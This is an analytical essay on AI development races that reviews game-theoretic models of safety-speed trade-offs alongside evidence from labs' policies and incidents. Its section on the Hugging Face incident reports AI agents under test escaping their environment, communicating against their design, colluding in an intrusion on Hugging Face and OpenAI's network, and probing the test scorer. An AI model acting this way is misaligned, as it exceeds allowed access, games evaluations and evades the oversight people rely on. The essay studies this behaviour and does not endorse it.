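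Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster, for example by testing an unfinished system. A weak competitor then has more reason to be careful, since its choices matter even if it loses. But each competitor also controls less of the total risk and so gains less from its own caution. The second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous. In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

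Openness has another advantage if competitors can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and may both slow down for fear of a shared disaster. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. The longer this delay, the more tempting it is to speed up and the harder it is for both firms to stay slow. In the 2016 model, everyone chooses only once, so information can reveal how close a rival is but cannot help enforce restraint.

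### Does safety always cost speed?

All these results assume a safety-speed trade-off, where time and resources spent on safety slow a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this slowdown an "alignment tax" and gives safety testing as an example. Money can create the same trade-off, as in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), where developers split their spending between safety and performance.

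Some safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, this makes AI more reliable. Customers also want reliability, so a company may do this work even during a race.

The 2016 model can show how much difference this makes. Suppose that every team reaches a safety level of 0.3 without losing any speed, because customers demand reliable products, and that only further precautions slow it down. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.5. At e = 0.4, it stays at 0.5. The leader used to give up speed for all of that safety, but now does so only for the 0.2 above what customers demand. It adds no more because further precautions would tempt the follower to overtake.

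A product may also need only certain kinds of safety to sell well. Customers notice when a chatbot makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to notice whether its developer spent three months checking that a more powerful system would let people switch it off. The trade-off is probably greatest for the precautions that matter most to existential risk.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* defends this kind of model for developers who are reasonable but rushed. It adds that progress in capability can lead such a developer to devote more resources to safety, which complicates the idea that capability and safety always compete. The model fits other situations badly, because a precaution's political feasibility may not depend mainly on how much it reduces usefulness.

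### Spending better safety techniques on speed

When an activity becomes safer, the people who take part may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Trager and four co-authors modeled this effect in AI competition, and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the group asks why AI systems might be just as dangerous after a breakthrough that made them cheaper to align with human values, even if every company knew about it.

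A company can use a safety breakthrough to build the same system as before at a lower risk, or a more powerful system at the old risk. If its rivals choose power, it has a reason to do the same. In some cases, this cancels the whole safety benefit. It can even leave the total risk higher than before, but Modeling Cooperation consider that unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

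The benefit remains if companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't turn extra safety into performance. Safety breakthroughs may therefore help most when developers are reckless. The example of free safety shows the same pattern. At e = 1, the follower had already dropped every precaution, so all of the free safety was a gain. At e = 0.4, it was still willing to keep a safety level of 0.3, so the free safety replaced precautions that had slowed it down. Even then, a larger free amount of 0.4 would have raised the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.6.

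The kind of breakthrough also matters. Suppose a new technique halves how much each precaution slows a team down, instead of giving every team a fixed amount of safety without slowing it down. The leader's safety level then doubles to 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2, it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 at e = 1 and from 0.5 to complete safety at e = 0.4. In a race, research that reduces how much additional precautions slow teams down could therefore do much more good than research that makes every system slightly safer by default.

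Risk compensation can occur even when a laboratory has no competitors. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory deciding how capable to make its AI. If the laboratory cares about its own survival but always gains from greater capability, better safety techniques can lead it to push capability so far that a catastrophe becomes more likely. Similarly, if aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown and there would have been fewer crashes in total. Once flying was common, though, further safety work reduced crashes per flight, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

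Racing drivers have much more to gain from recklessness, because going slightly faster may turn a loss into a win. Studies of NASCAR, the American motor-racing series, have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they are better protected. AI developers may be more like racing drivers than airlines if a small lead can win them a very large prize.

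### When careless developers pay for their own mistakes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) changes two features of the 2016 model. The race takes many rounds, and the danger falls mainly on the team that causes it. In each round, every team chooses to be safe or unsafe. Safe teams pay a small cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move faster, for example at 1.5 times normal speed. Teams earn some income from existing products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

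An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it was unsafe. In each round, others may also discover its carelessness, in which case it earns nothing from that round. Han and colleagues simulate a population in which teams tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than assuming that teams calculate the best strategy.

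In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from each round. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it but finish 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if neither suffers a setback. The teams are better off both being safe only if the probability of a setback is above one third.

A higher risk is needed before teams actually choose safety. Suppose that a team is as likely to meet a safe rival as an unsafe one, and count the whole prize as 1. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe team, before any setback, earns at a rate of 1.5 against a safe rival and 0.75 against another unsafe team. Safety pays better only if the probability of a setback is above 78%. This produces three outcomes:

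| Probability of a setback | What teams do | What would be better for them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Race unsafely | Racing unsafely |
| 33% to 78% | Race unsafely | Being safe |
| Above 78% | Stay safe | Being safe |

In the Han model, regulating unsafe behaviour would help only in the middle range of risk. A high enough risk can make carelessness unprofitable, because a careful team keeps what it has earned from its products when its rival has a setback. In the 2016 model, by contrast, close rivals at maximum enmity cut nearly all their precautions, even though disaster is then almost certain.

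The upper threshold of 78% depends on the debatable assumption that a safe team does not win the prize even when its unsafe rival fails. If the safe team could continue and collect the whole prize, the threshold would drop to about 54%.

In a long race, income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads without intervention. Han and colleagues even find cases where encouraging more risk would increase welfare, which they measure as the competitors' average earnings. A one-third chance of losing one's own profits may be acceptable for speed, but that doesn't show the same risk is acceptable when it also threatens people outside the race.

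Having more competitors reduces safety here too. In a short race, the range in which teams choose safety disappears as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a team that is unsafe and wins. Han and colleagues also report that their short-race results hold if the competitors share the losses from a setback. However, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe behaviour when a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Influencing those few well-connected teams could then change how the rest behave.

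Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this game on people. They paired participants and set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%, contrary to the preregistered prediction. A person's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

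The opponent's behaviour had a clearer effect. People were much more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one, and those who started out making unsafe choices tended to continue. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiment to confirm them.

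## Testing whether the danger itself would restrain the racers

Competitors who would die in the catastrophe have a reason to hold back, but only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, a country that holds back loses the race and is in just as much danger.

Theorists disagree about whether greater danger would stop a race, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much one side's restraint lowers the total chance of catastrophe.

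### A loss that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two countries that are both about to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first pays an investment cost, I, and receives the value of the AGI, V, if it turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe is π. If it isn't, both countries suffer a loss of D. In a winner-takes-all race, the expected payoffs are:

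Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

As an invented example, suppose that AGI is worth 30, the investment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each country 100, and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader's expected payoff is 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and the follower's is −20. A country therefore expects to lose by deploying, but if it expects its rival to deploy, it would still rather be the leader because it would expect to lose less.

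Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, which is 12.5 here, whatever the value of D. If D rose from 100 to 1,000, the leader would expect to lose 186 and the follower 200, so leading would still be better by 14.

A country that compared deploying with a world where nobody deployed would wait until V was above (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5 here. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a country deploys to stop its rival from going first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D is 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5, so greater danger widens it.

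In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence offers a country that refrains from a first strike a protection that the AGI race does not offer a country that refrains from racing. The country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its ability to retaliate deters the enemy, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive.

Tan also considers a social planner who cares about both countries and so counts the catastrophe twice, once for each. The planner waits to deploy until V is above 62.5. If V is 50, a country that weighs only its own losses expects to gain 10 by deploying, while the two countries together expect to lose 10. Such a country would therefore deploy too early even without a rival. Counting losses in the rest of the world would raise the planner's threshold further.

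The pressure increases if each country thinks it is the more careful one, though at most one can be right. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 10, which covers the whole investment cost, so it would deploy first even if the AGI were worthless. Tan calls this reduction the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people who most fear a catastrophe may race the hardest.

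### Would a smaller disaster stop the race?

Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not frighten competitors into cooperating, though some people hope it would. Tan's examples include an AI trading system that sets off a financial crash and an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. In Tan's view, such a disaster would raise each side's estimate of D without making victory less valuable. It could even speed up the race if each side blamed the other's poor safety standards.

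But an accident might also lower each side's estimate of π, which does matter in Tan's model because AGI is worth less if it probably won't work. If π fell from 80% to 40%, the threshold for going first would double from 12.5 to 25. Tan accepts that a severe enough accident could also lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

### What the cancellation depends on

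The loss cancels out exactly only if the rival is ready to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on safety. Suppose the rival needs another year, and the chance of safety rises from 80% to 90% in that time. Holding back now would halve the risk of catastrophe. Going first would then be worthwhile only if V were above 25, or above 137.5 if D were 1,000, so the size of the catastrophe would again affect the decision.

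Trusting the rival to hold back would make an even bigger difference. In the suicide region, a country that deploys expects to do worse than if nobody deployed, so it would have no reason to deploy if it were sure that its rival wouldn't. The payoffs there already favour restraint for a country that trusts its rival, which weakens Tan's argument that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A bigger catastrophe would make trust enough in more cases.

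### Two stable outcomes

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it is confident that the other is restrained, and racing if it is not. Game theorists often call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other's commitment will go after rabbits. In this game, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only mutual racing is.

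Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when an AGI race is an assurance game. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes two countries that choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both face an expected loss from catastrophe, c.

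Suppose A is 100 and B is 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the extra 30 percentage points are worth 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 24 and an assurance game if c is above 24. The table shows one country's payoffs when c is 40.

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
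| **Country keeps normal pace** | 60 | −4 |
| **Country accelerates** | 44 | 20 |

Accelerating lowers the country's payoff from 60 to 44 if the rival keeps to the normal pace, but raises it from −4 to 20 if the rival accelerates. The gain of 24 is the same for any value of c, because the rival has already created the whole danger. Tan's cancellation effect therefore also appears in the RAND model, but only when the rival is racing. Tan assumes the race is already under way, while Abraham and colleagues leave open what the rival will do.

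They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive at any time and countries earn income from weaker AI until it does. Suppose c is only 10, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 if AGI arrives that round. Restraint can still be stable if it earns enough more than accelerating in the meantime, which means about 1.6 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and 14 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, unless c is above 24, in which case it becomes easier. Threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach can also help if countries can detect breaches.

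Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, beliefs that might lead the United States to race. They argue that, on these same assumptions, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a bleaker game in which the United States and China sabotage each other's progress. Adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation in that game too.

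### When restraint pays even against a racer

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state's restraint can reduce the danger even if its rival races. Each of two states either races to build superintelligence or pauses to make it as safe as possible. A racer's system has an 85% chance of being safe, and a pauser's is certain to be. Whether a catastrophe occurs depends only on the winner's system. A state gets 1 for winning safely and −C for a catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all race, it gets 0 for losing to a safe system.

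One way to judge the size of C is to imagine offering a leader a choice between a safe defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or extinction. The leader would accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction if C is 2, but at most about 4% if C is 22.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, and that a state which races alone wins 90% of the time. If the rival pauses, the payoffs are:

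Pause: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Race: 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C

Pausing is better if C is above 0.265/0.135, or about 2. If the rival races, the payoffs are:

Pause: 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C

Race: 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15C) − 0.5 × 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C

Pausing is now better only if C is above 0.325/0.015, or about 22. This gives three kinds of race:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Kind of game |
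|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 to 22 | Pause | Race | Assurance game |
| Above 22 | Pause | Pause | Restraint pays even alone |

A state that pauses gives up a similar share of the prize whether its rival pauses (0.265) or races (0.325), but it gains much more safety if the rival pauses too. In that case, its restraint cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 13.5% to zero. If the rival races, restraint cuts the risk only from 15% to 13.5%, because the rival will probably win.

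Pausing is worthwhile when C is greater than the prize given up divided by the risk removed. In the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, pausing against a racing rival removes no risk at all, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify it. The same thing happens in the moratorium model if a lone racer is certain to win:

| Chance that a lone racer wins | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
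|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 99% | 2.3 | 277 |
| 100% | 2.3 | No value is high enough |

The 82% figure follows from one of Roussel and colleagues' settings, and the other figures are illustrations. As a lone racer becomes more certain to win, the case for pausing alone soon disappears, but the case for pausing together hardly changes. Making victory less valuable strengthens both cases. If the loser of a safe race gets 30% of what the winner gets, the two thresholds in the 90% example fall from 2 to 1.1 and from 22 to 15.

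### How far to trust the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. Their formula gives each state an even chance of a safe win when both pause, which makes pausing worth 0.5. A moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence would be worth the same only to a state that values it halfway between winning and losing.

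*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives a rule for this kind of moratorium. The rule gives the chance of catastrophe needed to turn the race into an assurance game, based on how much worse a catastrophe would be than building nothing and how much better winning would be. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. A commenter replied that leaders might value winning very highly, for example because they hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. If winning were as good as the catastrophe is bad, the required chance would be 50%.

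Developers also have more options than racing or pausing. If C is 3 and the rival pauses, racing has a payoff of 0.36 in the 90% example, compared with 0.5 for pausing. But by the formula that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that cut only some of its precautions and accepted a 5% risk of catastrophe would win about 68% of the time and have a payoff of 0.54. A state that would never race outright might therefore still drop some precautions. If states could choose any level of safety, C would have to be above about 6.3, instead of 2, for full restraint to be stable. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close rivals similarly undercut each other's safety levels in small steps.

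### How much one side can lower the risk

A strong leader can greatly reduce the risk by pausing, even if the laggard races. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both raced or both paused. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 5% to about 32%, assuming a lone racer gets the same advantage as in the 90% example. The total risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 5%, because the careful leader will probably still win. The leader does better by pausing if C is above 1.3, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 4.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

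*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a scenario where the leader starts six months ahead. The follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it needs twelve months to catch up if the leader stops. The leader can use that time for safety research and still finish first. Global risk is 80% if both sides race, 29% if only the leader pauses for a year, and 27% if both do. These figures follow from the scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts.

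They also depend on the assumption that whichever side finishes first removes the danger posed by the other. With that assumption, a 24-month pause by both sides reduces the risk to 7%. If both programmes instead continue to completion, the same pause leaves a risk of 79%.

Even a large reduction in risk may not persuade a state to hold back alone. In the game Gan uses to study agreements, one side's restraint cuts the risk from 40% to 20%, yet each side still prefers to race if its rival does. Gan assumes that control over the technology is worth four times as much to a country as everything else it gets from surviving, but no evidence supports any particular value for that ratio.

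Restraint might be much more effective if the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose each racer's system has a separate 15% chance of causing one, regardless of who finishes first. Two racers would create a total risk of about 28%, and either could cut it to 15% by pausing. In the 90% example, the value of C needed to justify pausing against a racer would fall from 22 to about 2.2. This doesn't hold in every model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that competitors took less care when a loser could also cause a disaster. It also doesn't apply if the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, as the LessWrong post assumes.

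In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can also reduce the shared danger. The risk depends on how far the most advanced system is ahead of safety research, so it falls while the leader pauses and its rival catches up. If the danger is low, firms that start level will not permanently slow down together. If it is moderate, both racing and slowing down are equilibria. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

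The gain from racing can be small. In one example with moderate danger, a leader whose rival never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it gets by slowing down until the rival catches up. Faster safety research and more patience about profits both make restraint easier to sustain. But even safety research that almost keeps pace with the fastest possible development doesn't rule out racing. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so firms that also cared about the deaths would slow down more readily.

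### Whether the sides believe in the danger

Competitors act on the danger they perceive. Suppose C is 5 for both states, but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the other thinks the risk is only 1%. In the 90% example, the confident state values racing against a paused rival at 0.846 and pausing at 0.5, so it races. The worried state then expects −0.575 if it pauses and −0.325 if it races, so its rival's lower estimate of the risk leads it to join a race it considers very dangerous.

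Each state therefore has to recognise the danger and know that the other does too. Abraham and colleagues call this common knowledge and think cooperation will also require ways to verify what each country is doing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. They cite a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But public concern is weak evidence of how governments weigh extinction against losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but adds that outsiders would find this hard to interpret.

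Beliefs about the rival's plans also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is certain to do so. They also point out that a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race.

### What would stop each kind of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back does not help, because racing is still the best reply. The payoffs have to change. Governments could penalise unsafe deployment, competitors could agree to share the prize, or better evidence of the danger could lead each side to count a catastrophe as a greater loss. Precautions that slowed development less would also help, because a lone racer would gain less of an advantage by skipping them.

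In an assurance game, each side will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and it needs less confidence when the danger is greater. In the 90% example, a state should pause if it puts the chance of its rival pausing above 67% when C is 3, 38% when C is 5, and 14% when C is 10. Monitoring can therefore be useful even when it is far from perfect. But mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so a false report of cheating could restart the race.

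If a state is better off showing restraint even when its rival races, it doesn't have to wait for an agreement. It only has to recognise how dangerous its own racing is, so credible evidence of the danger is especially valuable. A state with a large lead may reach this position well before its rivals do. It could then slow down first, but it would still need an agreement or other pressure to make the others follow.

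## Checking whether AI companies and states are racing this way

Game-theoretic models show how competitors would behave if certain assumptions held. To find out whether real competition makes developers less careful, an investigator has to show that a developer took fewer precautions and that it would have taken more without a rival. The second is much harder to prove, because a company with no competitors might also hurry to please its investors or overestimate how safe its product was.

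The most direct evidence would be a document in which a company drops a precaution and cites its rivals as the reason. Employees can describe pressure that no company would admit to in a published policy, but each sees only part of a decision, and some have quarrelled with their employer. An accident can show that developers were careless without showing why.

### Changes to companies' safety policies

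Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

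Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and gave competition as a reason. Its other reason, the lack of regulation, is closely related because regulation would have held its competitors to the same rule. The explanation isn't conclusive, because a company may find it easier to blame its rivals than to admit that it no longer wants to keep a burdensome promise. The change also doesn't show that Anthropic has since trained a model that the old policy would have stopped.

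Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for risk reports and external reviews, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. These measures may make a company more careful in some respects, but they restrain it less than a duty to stop would, because it could publish a worrying report and keep training.

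In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has made such an adjustment. But if every company had a similar clause, the least careful one could give the others grounds to loosen their requirements.

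The head of Google DeepMind has voiced similar concerns. Semafor reports that he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. His comment reflects his view of the competition, not a change in Google DeepMind's policy.

### Testing time and resignations

In 2024, OpenAI reportedly fit the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a Washington Post report that members of the safety team felt pressure to finish in time for a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. In 2025, The Decoder noted further reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

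Testing can take less time without being less careful if automated tests replace slow manual work, and OpenAI's 2025 framework relies partly on automation. But automation doesn't explain planning a party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Still, a fixed launch date is evidence of haste, and only indirectly of competition.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his argument that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moves between releases too fast to take proper precautions. OpenAI usually releases a system, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)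 quotes his objection that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson was well placed to know how much time each launch left for safety work. He blames the company's culture, and competition may have been one of several things that shaped it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. He also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger repeated the warning about extinction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Within days, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower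 progress at the frontier, so the company's leadership accepted part of the criticism. But Coxon's warning is better evidence that insiders fear the technology than that rivalry has made their employers careless.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software weaknesses, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

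The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had found the answers. It did not, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and reports that observers saw it as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It does not meet the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires regaining control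 to be at least extremely costly.

OpenAI already had precautions that might have prevented the attack. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

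Staff missed several warnings. One team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate problem, and the tests resumed. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack.

Neither investigation shows that competition contributed. OpenAI's account doesn't mention it, and METR examined the agents' behaviour, not the company's decisions. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that OpenAI chose the investigators and limited what they could examine. Three researchers had six days on site and relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts.

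The evidence of haste comes from journalists. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report about two employees who had emailed executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

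In another press report, relayed by OODA Loop, more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to develop the best cybersecurity capabilities. Some said that OpenAI had received warnings that its approach could lead to a hacking incident.

These reports make it plausible that competitive haste contributed, but the claim about Anthropic rests on anonymous sources. Extending existing monitoring to a few more tests would also have taken much less time than most safety work, so a company could neglect it through poor organisation as well as haste.

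OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers who had helped investigate the incident, over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three published a letter answering the allegations and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. The dispute may discourage other employees from speaking up, but it provides little evidence about whether competition caused the original failure.

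### Companies that slowed down

According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts thought the models involved might be dangerous enough for OpenAI's own policy to require a pause in their development. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. In September, it scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

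David Tan had predicted that a limited disaster would not frighten competitors into cooperating. This one did lead OpenAI, the company responsible, to slow down for a time, at what it calls "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Competitors showed less sign of cooperating. Jackson and Ford criticise Anthropic for not responding to the pause, even though it had earlier spoken in favour of pausing.

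By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all called for slower development. Connor Martin, an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and checks on each other's behaviour could help.

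Investors may make restraint harder. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Calling for everyone to slow down costs a company less than slowing down on its own, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that safety concerns would delay his company's share sale.

A company that holds back a release may still be racing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of the debate was about keeping future models for internal use. A company that did this would protect the public from misuse, but could still use the models to build more powerful ones.

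### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies more careful. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to adopt them. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and competitors can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

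This mechanism is plausible, and Amodei has seen it firsthand. He also has an interest in believing in it, because it is part of his reason for running an AI company. It should work best for practices that recruits and customers can see. They are less likely to know whether a company monitors every internal test, which was one of the precautions missing before the Hugging Face attack.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

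The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence at the same time as a race to better safety practices. He believes even the best current practices are far from adequate, which would make this a bad trade-off. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence the others. On the hiring example, he worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

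Both effects could be real. Judging the strategy would require comparing the safety improvements Anthropic caused elsewhere with the time its progress took away from safety work. The end of Anthropic's pause pledge suggests that competition can also weaken a practice that one company adopts alone.

### Race games with people and language models

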